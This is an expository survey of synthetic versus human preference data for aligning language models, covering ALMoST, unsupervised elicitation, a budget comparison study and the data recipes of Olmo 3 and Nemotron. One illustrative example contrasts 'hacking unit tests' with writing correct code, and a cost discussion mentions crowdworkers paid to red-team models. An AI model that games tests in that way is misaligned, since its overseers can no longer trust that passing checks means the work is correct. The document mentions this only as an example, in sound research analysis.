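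The rule in the last row needed no judge because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better (a later section returns to such pairs). It gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules with both alternatives.

These results show that a small gain from preference labels can be due to poor answer pairs, but they do not refute Sharma and colleagues. The comparison includes no model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers, and some of the 30 models may have been better than the sources of Tülu 3's demonstrations. The method also saves only on labeling, because all 30 models had to answer every prompt first. It is therefore most useful where judging is the expensive part, as it would be with human experts.

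## ALMoST and the attempt to do without an aligned teacher

Zephyr, like Alpaca, learned from models that OpenAI had aligned with human labels. Self-Instruct had avoided such a teacher but covered only the first stage. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce all three stages using only base models. They called the result ALMoST, short for "Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset".

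ALMoST also changes the order of the stages. It starts with the reward model, which then helps to select the demonstrations for SFT, and PPO follows as before. Training a reward model requires preference labels, and in 2023 a base model was a poor judge of answers. Kim and colleagues therefore decided in advance which kinds of answers would be better, instead of using a judge.

### Ranking answers by assumption

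The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA generated 10,000 queries with a version of the Self-Instruct loop. LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters then answered them. The researchers put a few example dialogues before each query so that the base models would continue the text as an assistant would.

Kim and colleagues used two sets of examples. The "HHH" dialogues (for helpful, honest and harmless) came from a collection of 14 that Anthropic researchers wrote in 2021. For the "Faithful" set, Kim's team rewrote such dialogues by hand to make the answers fuller. When a user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, the HHH assistant first checks that the user means the cooking water, while the Faithful assistant gives a numbered list of reasons.

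The ranking assumes that larger models answer better than smaller ones, that more examples help, and that better examples help. The table shows the ranking for the query "What is the most common language in South America?" Kim and colleagues published the first four answers, and the fifth is invented. The last column is from a separate check in which GPT-4 compared each combination with Alpaca on 80 other questions, with the answers presented in both orders.

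| Assumed rank | Model and examples | Answer | Wins, ties and losses against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B, 3 Faithful | Spanish, with 410 million speakers plus 17.7 million Brazilians, "about 537 million" in all | 77, 13, 70 |
| 2 | 30B, 5 HHH | Doesn't know, but will search the web | 39, 21, 100 |
| 3 | 13B, 3 HHH | "Spanish is the most common language in South America." | 17, 17, 126 |
| 4 | 7B, 3 HHH | "Spanish." | 12, 14, 134 |
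| 5 | 7B, 1 HHH | "That depends on the country." | 12, 15, 133 |

Five ranked answers form ten pairs, several of which are mislabelled. The second answer is useless because the model cannot search the web, yet it ranks above two answers that address the question. The top answer contains false statistics. Its figures do not add up, and South America has fewer than 450 million people, nearly half of them in Brazil, where the main language is Portuguese. The third answer chooses the same language without these errors.

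The order holds on average for the top three ranks, but GPT-4's verdicts don't support ranking three examples above one for the 7B model. They also show that the assumptions can conflict. The 7B model with three Faithful examples won 52 comparisons, more than the 30B model with five HHH examples, so good examples mattered more than a fourfold difference in size. Kim and colleagues avoided this by pairing the Faithful examples only with the largest model.

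A later measurement gives some idea of ALMoST's error rate. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ranked every answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model above one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. ALMoST's error rate could be higher or lower, since its models were older and its pairs differed in other ways.

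### What the two filters removed

Kim and colleagues first applied simple rules. One discards answers that begin with phrases such as "I don't know", which removes the second answer above and all four pairs that contain it. Another keeps a pair only if the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one or longer than a threshold set half a standard deviation below the mean length.

The length rule is meant to catch failed generations. When a user asked what the assistant could say about the moon, the 13B model replied "What would you like to know?" and the 7B model gave some facts. Ranking by model size alone would have put the 13B model's reply first, but the length rule discarded the pair. The rule also discards a correctly labelled pair in the South American example, where "Spanish." ranks above "That depends on the country". The rule has a threshold because always requiring the preferred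 answer to be longer would teach the reward model to score answers by length.

Five pairs remain in the example, including the one where the false statistics rank above the plain answer. The length rule cannot catch this error because the false answer is the longest.

The other filter is a reward model trained on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. It removes a pair when it scores the two responses in the opposite order to the assumed ranking. Used alone, it matched human preferences only 63.7% of the time on a test described below. But a weak filter can still help if its errors are unrelated to those of the assumed rankings. Suppose 80 of 100 assumed rankings are right. The filter would keep about 51 of these and about 7 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 88% of the remaining rankings would be right, but it would discard about 42 pairs.

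The filters left 13,687 comparisons, fewer than 1.4 per query.

### The reward model against human labels

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these comparisons to serve as the reward model. They tested it on pairs from Anthropic's human helpfulness data, their only comparison with human labels.

| Training data for the reward model | Comparisons | Agreement with human choices, % |
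|---|---|---|
| None (always choose the longer answer) | – | 59.4 |
| StackExchange votes | 25,057 | 63.7 |
| ALMoST's synthetic comparisons | 13,687 | 65.2 |
| Human labels, single-turn conversations | 11,738 | 65.2 |
| Human labels, all conversations | 43,835 | 71.8 |

The synthetic comparisons did as well as a similar number of human ones, which is a good result because only the human training labels came from the same collection as the test. Kim and colleagues describe the synthetic score of 65.2% as 90% of the performance with the full human dataset. Guessing would score 50%, so it is fairer to compare the gains over chance, which are 15.2 points for the synthetic labels and 21.8 for the full human dataset. By that measure, the synthetic labels achieved about 70% of the full human dataset's gain.

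The result depended mostly on the simple rules. Removing the StackExchange filter lowered accuracy only to 63.3%, while removing the rules lowered it to 55.5%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. The raw ranking was therefore too noisy to use by itself. Google's RLAIF study had shown that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained with it.

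### Demonstrations chosen by the reward model

For the SFT stage, one prompted LLaMA model played the user and another, prompted with the Faithful examples, played the assistant. At each assistant turn, the model generated four answers, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the resulting 19,752 demonstrations.

They also tested how much the selection contributed. The benchmark in the table has 221 questions, and for each one a model must choose the more helpful, harmless or honest of two answers. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with Alpaca.

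| How the demonstrations were made | Benchmark score | Win rate against Alpaca, % |
|---|---|---|
| HHH examples, no selection | 61.3 | 15.0 |
| Faithful examples, no selection | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| Faithful examples, best of four | 67.8 | 54.3 |

Switching from the HHH examples to the Faithful ones, a few dialogues that people had rewritten by hand, raised the win rate by 25 points, compared with 14 points for selection by the reward model, which was trained on synthetic preferences. One sample suggests that selection made the answers more informative. When asked for help with setting up an online store, the model trained without selection replied "Sure, what would you like to know?", while the model trained with it described two services and gave prices for one of them.

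PPO then ran for 80,000 episodes on about 20,000 prompts, so the policy answered each prompt about four times. The KL penalty was 0.05, somewhat stronger than InstructGPT's.

### Eighteen annotations and 25,000 votes

ALMoST uses more human input than the 18 annotations Kim and colleagues count, which are 10 seed queries and 8 example dialogues. Their published code supplies 100 seed queries instead of 10. People also wrote the instructions for the simulated user and the assistant, and chose the ranking rule and the phrases to filter out.

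The StackExchange votes are a larger omission. They are human preference labels covering 25,057 comparisons, though nobody collected them for this purpose. But the method does not seem to depend heavily on them, since the reward model lost only 1.9 points without the filter based on them. The released script leaves out this filter and applies only the simple rules. The repository lists the reinforcement learning code as still to come, which makes the final stage harder to reproduce.

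ALMoST still used far less paid human work than InstructGPT, and its training data contained no answers or judgements from an aligned model. ALMoST used GPT-4 only as an evaluator.

### The results at each stage

PPO raised the benchmark score from 67.8 to 68.8, a gain of about two of the 221 questions. The gain on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model rejects common misconceptions, was larger, from 31.5 to 38.0. But the benchmark's honesty score fell. That score measures something different from TruthfulQA, since it depends heavily on whether the model admits uncertainty. The filters may have contributed to the fall because they discarded answers that began with "I don't know". This left the reward model with few examples of an assistant admitting ignorance and many in which a long, confident answer won.

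The researchers paid crowd workers to compare ALMoST's answers with other models' on 80 questions, with three workers for each comparison. They told the workers to judge content, not style. Workers preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time. They preferred it to Dolly-v2, a model trained on human-written demonstrations, 58.5% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 58.8% according to its body. Against Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, ALMoST won 25% of comparisons, tied 25% and lost 50%.

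With only 80 questions, a share of 55% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Agreement among the workers was also moderate at best. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 overall, 0.34 for the comparison with Alpaca and 0.27 for the one with Vicuna.

The comparison with Alpaca is the fairest of the three, as both models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It suggests that ranking by assumption could roughly replace text-davinci-003 as a source of chat behaviour. Longer answers may account for some of ALMoST's success, though. In a published sample about time management, ALMoST gave a numbered list with several sentences under each item, and Alpaca gave three sentences in all.

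The comparison with Dolly-v2 is weak evidence about human data. Dolly-v2 was built on Pythia, a different family of base models, so it may have lost because of its base model rather than its demonstrations. Dolly's demonstrations had also done much worse than Open Assistant's in the 2023 comparison on LLaMA. Kim and colleagues did not train LLaMA through the same stages on human demonstrations and human preference labels, so their results don't measure the gap in quality between finished policies trained on synthetic and human data.

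The result against Vicuna shows that an aligned teacher was still useful. Vicuna was trained from the same base model as ALMoST, but on ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts.

ALMoST also did badly on tests of knowledge and language, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In LAMBADA, one of these tests, the model must predict the missing last word of a passage.

| Model (all 7B) | MMLU | LAMBADA |
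|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 31.3 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 40.3 | 64.1 |
| ALMoST after SFT | 31.5 | 68.0 |
| ALMoST after PPO | 28.9 | 65.4 |

PPO lowered both scores, as it had lowered some of GPT-3's. Alpaca's lead on MMLU may be due more to the test format than to new knowledge, since the test gave the models no worked examples. ALMoST's training data was chat, and Kim and colleagues say their method mostly targets values such as helpfulness.

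### A test with human labels on the same base model

Two years later, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reported the comparison that ALMoST lacked. Researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions had a base model label preference pairs, then compared the resulting assistant with one trained on human labels. They searched for a set of labels that was coherent according to the base model, so they did not need to assume which answers were better.

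Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, treats each comparison as a claim that is true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". A set of labels $D$ receives the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the base model predicts each label $y_i$ for a claim $x_i$, given all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

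One of the examples from Wen and colleagues has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Labelling claims 2 and 4 true and the others false involves no contradiction. Neither does labelling claims 1 and 4 true and the others false, but only the first set of labels fits a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first set and 0.5 in the second (invented figures), the log probabilities sum to about −0.4 and −2.8, so the first set scores higher. Reversing every label in that set would also be coherent in a sense, but it would conflict with what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

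Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, has the model predict that claim's label from the existing ones, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The search can return to earlier claims, so it corrects most bad initial labels.

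Wen and colleagues first tried this on 2,048 pairs of answers from the Alpaca preference data, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. After training on its own labels, the model matched the majority of four human labels on 68.0% of test pairs, compared with 65.5% after training on single human labels and 65.2% after training on GPT-4o's. The lead over human labels was about 23 of the 933 test pairs. When the researchers gave the model labels that were as accurate as its own but had the mistakes placed at random, it did substantially worse.

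The larger test used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". One reward model learned from these labels and another from the human labels Anthropic uses in production. Each then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels are higher quality.

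This is much stronger evidence than ALMoST's that a model can supply preference labels without an aligned teacher, because both assistants had the same base model and training tasks. Its weakness is that the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus scored the answers, and no people compared them. If that reward model had learned from similar human labels, it would probably have favoured the assistant trained on them, so this bias is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment also replaced only the preference labels, whereas ALMoST replaced the demonstrations too.

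*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same labelling method to moral judgements. A Mistral-based reward model trained without human labels reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a version trained with them.

The method can only bring out concepts that the base model already has. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance, since nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. A company whose policy differs from common ideas of helpfulness would have the same problem unless it wrote the policy down. Wen and colleagues suggest combining their method with a written constitution and having people check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

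## Human and synthetic preference data bought with the same budget

Most of the comparisons so far used equal numbers of human and synthetic examples. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead spent the same amount on each kind of data and compared the resulting assistants.

"Replicating InstructGPT's Alignment Steps with Synthetic Data" trains three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Every run uses SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on the preference pairs. The budgets are $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus $13,000 for human data only, because the smaller sums buy very few human examples. Each configuration has two runs, with different samples of the data.

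For summarisation, the researchers used TL;DR, the human data from OpenAI's 2020 project. For helpfulness, they used three public collections of human data: Nvidia's HelpSteer3, Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP).

### The synthetic pairs and their cost

The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B generated the synthetic data. Given a short description of a persona and one sample conversation to show the format, it generated both sides of a new conversation of one to three turns. It generated the last answer twice, with different random seeds. For the summarisation task, it generated a Reddit post and two summaries of it. In one published sample, a corporate insider asks other users whether to expose the company's hollow environmental promises. Filters removed about half of the drafts, partly because the model often reused a few templates regardless of persona.

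Another model, Qwen3 32B, then compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the answer it chose in most comparisons became the preferred one. About 105,000 helpfulness pairs and 110,000 summarisation pairs remained.

At commercial rates from July 2026, a pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Banerjee and colleagues put a human example at $1.30, so the same money buys very different amounts:

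| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

Judging made up 98.5% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness data. It cost $1,052.67, compared with $15.56 for writing the data, because the judge produced about 390 tokens for each of its 3.4 million votes. The average vote matched the majority 91.9% of the time, so a single vote per pair would have given the same label for roughly nine pairs in ten and made the data about 22 times cheaper.

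### Early gains and a plateau

A third model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, evaluated the finished policies by comparing their answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in human test data. The helpfulness data came from Anthropic's collection and the summarisation data from TL;DR.

The first few hundred dollars of synthetic data brought most of the improvement in helpfulness. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, and for Olmo it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. At these budgets, HelpSteer3, the best human source, left all three models close to their starting win rates. With $13,000 of HelpSteer3, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best win rates from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

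According to the abstract, human data closes the gap at budgets "roughly two orders of magnitude larger". But the researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Olmo and Llama barely improved on win rates near zero until the $13,000 tier, where Llama reached 59%, compared with a synthetic peak of 72%. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and a little human data made it worse. Banerjee and colleagues added further tiers to follow its recovery:

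| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 |
| 76 | $100 | 33 |
| 230 | $300 | 20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 |

Even with 12,000 human examples, Qwen performed worse than it did with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data (between 10,000 and 20,000 pairs). The numbers of examples are similar, so price can't fully explain the difference. According to this judge, the synthetic data was also better example for example.

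The age of the human data is a likely reason. The TL;DR summaries date from 2020 or earlier, while the synthetic ones came from a model built on Llama 3.1, which was released in 2024. The test compared each policy's summaries with the preferred TL;DR summaries, so a policy that imitated those perfectly would win about half the time. DPO can raise the win rate further, but Qwen's 53% and Llama's 59% are not far above half. A policy trained on a newer model's summaries doesn't face this limit, so on this task the study partly compares newer answers with older ones. The study has no condition in which people labeled the synthetic pairs, which would have isolated the effect of the labels.

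The smallest human budgets were also at a disadvantage because they allowed few training updates. Training made two passes through the data in batches of 16, so 76 examples gave about 10 updates per stage, while 98,000 gave more than 12,000. OpenAI had made 16 passes through InstructGPT's demonstrations, and more passes might have helped here too. The untrained models also wrote rambling summaries that averaged 469 tokens, and the evaluation judge had instructions to reject any summary longer than the post. Much of the early gain from synthetic data may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly and stop. A project that starts from an existing assistant would gain less from learning this.

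### Why synthetic data stopped helping

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so additional examples probably added less and less new information. Self-Instruct had levelled off similarly until a stronger model rewrote the answers.

The pairs may also have been less informative than they could have been, because both answers came from the same model with the same instructions. Melikidze and colleagues had found that a policy learns more from pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The study did not try a stronger generator or pairs with more contrast, so its plateau is evidence only about this pipeline, and a better one could level off higher.

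As Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell at $1,000, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. For Llama's summaries, this share rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as the win rate declined. Counting unfinished sentences costs almost nothing, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest running a full evaluation when the share rises sharply. The check does not work for models trained on TL;DR, because the human-chosen summaries in that dataset often lack a final full stop.

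### Splitting the money between the two

The researchers also divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data. A human helpfulness example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the budget on human data would still yield about 14 synthetic examples for each human one. They therefore tested only splits with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. The 95% split has 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and the 99% split has 9,900 and about 13,000.

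In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama summarisers trained on mixed data won between 52% and 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Qwen's helpfulness results came closest to an exception. At two of the splits, a single run slightly beat the best human-only result, but the averages did not.

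Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the mixture diluted whichever source was better. Summaries from the mixed models averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 from the synthetic-only models, which hints at a more specific explanation. The mixed models may have learned to summarize real Reddit posts in the style of TL;DR, since the test posts resembled the human part of their training data.

The researchers conclude that developers do better to commit to one source, which is too broad a conclusion from random mixtures tested in a single training run. Rather than being mixed in at random, human labels could go to the cases where they help most, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which spends on a small human-labelled core and has models label the rest.

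### Human datasets of very different quality

With SHP, all three models scored lower on helpfulness than their untrained baselines. The dataset infers preferences from Reddit scores, not from people asked to judge the answers as an assistant's replies. A comment counts as better than another on the same post if it was posted later but has a higher score. This removes the advantage older comments have from collecting votes for longer, but comments also gain votes by being funny, visible or in agreement with the community.

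The format is also a problem, because SFT on forum comments teaches a model to write like a forum user, and the judge compared it with an assistant. Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve SHP by keeping only pairs from four question-and-answer forums, including those on baking and engineering, where one score was more than twice the other, with at most one pair per post. These filters did not close the gap.

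HelpSteer3 was prepared much more carefully. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 17 models to real users' prompts. Three to five annotators compared each pair and explained their choice in a sentence or two, without help from language models. The researchers dropped outlying judgements and discarded pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed.

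Models trained on Anthropic's data did better than those trained on SHP and worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from Anthropic's collection. (An appendix lists Anthropic's data as used only for evaluation, which contradicts the main text.) Wang and colleagues had already rated that collection as poor by the standards of 2025, because its answers came from a few weak models and its crowdworkers had little quality control. As with TL;DR, the ranking of the three sources reflects who wrote the answers as well as who judged them. A finding that human data does worse than synthetic data depends heavily on which human data the researchers bought.

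### How reliable the prices are

The $1.30 figure comes from a different kind of work, in which crowdworkers tried to make a model behave badly. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 38,961 of these conversations. That is at least $1.54 per conversation, or $1.33 per example if the total is divided by the roughly 45,000 examples in the public release.

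But the workers also chose the more harmful of two answers after each turn, and a conversation usually had up to four turns. If each choice counts as a label, a label could cost as little as 40 cents, including the writing of the messages. Ganguli and colleagues estimate, though, that engineers' time and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold. HelpSteer3 probably also cost more than $1.30 per pair, since that price would leave each of its three to five annotators with 26 to 43 cents for reading two long answers and writing a justification.

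Other estimates vary widely. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, takes its range from older work, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of labeling TikTok comments for hate speech.

| Source of the estimate | Task | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | Comparing answers to instructions | $0.30 | $0.006 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Comparing Reddit summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
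| *Balancing the Budget*, 2025 | Annotation in general | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 | Classifying short comments | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Comparing answers or summaries | $1.30 | $0.010–0.019, including writing the pair |

The model price in Google's 2023 estimate was for one GPT-4 judgement. The same task now costs about $0.0006 per vote with Qwen3 32B, a hundredth as much.

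Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for human prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but that range excludes most of the prices in the table. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per example, the 10,000 examples HelpSteer3 needed to overtake synthetic data for two of the models would cost $3,000 instead of $13,000. This would make human data a realistic choice for many more projects. The winner on summarisation would stay the same, because $1,000 would buy about 3,300 human examples and Qwen was still at 31% with 3,000.

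The synthetic price covers running Tülu 3 and Qwen3 but not training them. A developer can fairly ignore the training cost because anyone can download these models for free. But the synthetic pairs, like Alpaca's data, are distilled from existing assistants, so they don't show that a project could do without earlier human work. The human price also leaves out some costs, such as running the models that wrote HelpSteer3's answers.

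### Judges with the same tastes

Models labelled the synthetic data, and a model also graded the results, so a shared bias could make synthetic data appear to work better than it does. Suppose the labeller and the evaluation judge both favour a tidy, confident tone more than people do. The labeller would pick answers with that tone, SFT and DPO would train the policy to use it, and the judge would score the policy higher for it. Policies trained on human labels would gain less from this bias, because people with different tastes chose their training answers.

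Banerjee and colleagues reduced the risk by using a labeller and an evaluator from different developers. An experiment in *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much this helps. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Both teachers then compared the two students. The paper measures how far a student's win rate according to its own teacher exceeds the average of both teachers' figures. For example, if a student wins 60% of the time according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 20% of that average. Across both students and two benchmarks, the excess was 23.6%.

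When GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs for DPO, the excess fell to 5.2%, even though each judge was grading a policy trained on its own labels. In the budget study, the labeller likewise chose between answers it had not written, and a different model did the grading, so this kind of direct leakage was probably small. Leakage may also have come through the generator. If OpenAI models wrote some of the demonstrations used to train Tülu 3, then Tülu 3's style may resemble that of gpt-oss-20b.

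Judges from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only about two independent judges. One reason, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same error. A judge therefore overrates models weaker than itself, and the policies in the budget study may well have been weaker than their judge.

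The researchers also had a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, judge some of the same comparisons. It agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66% of the summarisation ones, so the results don't depend entirely on the quirks of one judge. But as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. In its data, judges' ratings of verbosity followed the raw length of answers much more closely than people's ratings did.

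Qwen3.8 is also from the same family as the model that labelled the training data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four model families each gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The effect should be weaker here, because Qwen3 chose the training answers but did not write them. Still, a second judge from an unrelated family would have been a better check.

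### What the human check can show

Only human judgements can reveal a bias that all the models share. Two authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task, following the same instructions as the judge. The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts, with Cohen's kappa in brackets, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80 (0.58) | 60 (0.21) |
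| First author and gpt-oss-20b | 72 (0.43) | 78 (0.56) |
| Second author and gpt-oss-20b | 76 (0.50) | 66 (0.30) |

On helpfulness, the judge clearly tracked something the two people also valued. But the 76% agreement rate comes from 50 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points. On summarisation, the authors agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so matching them is a weak test of the judge.

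Even with a larger sample, an agreement rate does not show which side the judge's errors favour. Suppose the judge and a person agree on 75 of 100 comparisons between a policy and the reference answers. If the judge's other 25 verdicts favour each side about equally, its win rate for the policy is roughly right. If 20 of them favour the policy and 5 the reference, the win rate is 15 points too high. The budget comparison is biased if such errors favour policies trained on synthetic data more than those trained on human data. Checking this would require separate human win rates for the two kinds of policy, and the paper reports none.

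A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with each other, but their ratings hardly depended on which system had written the summary. So the judge's agreement with two researchers who ran the study does not establish that ordinary readers would make the same choices.

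A further problem with summarisation is that the prompt for labelling the synthetic summaries shares much of its text with the prompt for evaluating the policies. Under both, summaries are judged on coverage, accuracy and coherence, with little weight given to polished sentences or the poster's tone. OpenAI's labellers followed different instructions in 2020. The synthetic data therefore trained the policies on many of the criteria later used to evaluate them. The two prompts for helpfulness have less in common, and on that task human data did catch up with synthetic data for two models.

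Policies trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers on average than those trained on human data, so a general bias towards long answers does not explain the advantage of synthetic data. Brevity may even have helped with summaries, because the evaluation prompt makes conciseness a condition that comes before coverage and accuracy.

These biases are unlikely to account for the largest differences. With $1,000 of human data, Llama's summaries won almost none of their comparisons, while synthetic data raised its win rate to as much as 72%. The ranking of the best results is less certain. Llama's human and synthetic peaks in summarisation were 13 points apart, and a shared marking scheme and a few points of leakage could explain part of that gap. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges also ranked two pairs of systems in the opposite order from people. If the judge did favour synthetic data, human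 data may overtake it on helpfulness at a budget below $13,000, and perhaps for Olmo as well.

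## Recipes since 2024 and the human data they keep

Controlled comparisons show the effect of replacing human data with synthetic data at one stage, but we can learn which kinds of human data developers still consider worth buying from published recipes for whole assistants. Since 2024, several open recipes have used very little purchased human data, while at least some of the largest companies have kept buying a great deal of it.

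### The turn to synthetic data

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an assistant whose alignment data was more than 98% synthetic. An older assistant, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, generated prompts from lists of topics and keywords. NVIDIA added real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Mixtral's answers to the real prompts got lower helpfulness scores than its answers to the synthetic ones, which suggests that the real prompts were harder.

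People annotated about 20,000 examples, half of them for SFT and half for a preference dataset called HelpSteer2. NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 to train a reward model that rates each answer on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and then used this model to rank and filter the synthetic data. Rating verbosity separately makes a long answer less likely to be rated helpful just because of its length. The reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o.

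A few months later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the Tülu 3 assistants. *Tulu 3* (2024) took prompts from public datasets and synthesised more for particular skills. According to Geng and colleagues, its preference stage started from 271,000 prompts. Strong models answered them, and GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt. Ai2 then used DPO to train the policy on the resulting pairs.

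Tülu 3 added a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution to a maths problem. This check replaces InstructGPT's reward model wherever a correct answer exists, but a person or a machine still has to supply the solution.

### Who supplied the data for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Ai2's next assistants, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The "Think" version writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Ai2 published the training data for both. The table shows where the Instruct data came from.

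| Stage | Training prompts | Answers | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,152,112, of which 302,406 from WildChat | Mostly models, such as GPT-4.1 | None |
| DPO | 259,922, mostly from the same datasets | Models of very different sizes | Model size for about half, GPT-4.1 for about half |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | The policy | Automatic checks, and Qwen3 32B for chat |

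The recipe has no human preference labels. Its human writing is mainly in the prompts. WildChat's real users, for example, wrote the prompts for 14% of the SFT set. The reinforcement learning stage also uses about 12,000 exam questions with answers, both written by experts. For Think, DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers even to the Open Assistant prompts, which people had already answered.

The researchers' own taste also helped determine which version of the model they kept. They put questions to the candidate models and read the answers, a procedure they call a "vibe test", and almost always preferred shorter, more direct answers. The unfiltered preference data favoured longer ones. In a fifth of the pairs that relied on model size, the preferred answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The researchers therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more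 than 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in maths, but the resulting 7B model, which gave shorter answers, improved more during reinforcement learning and ended up ahead.

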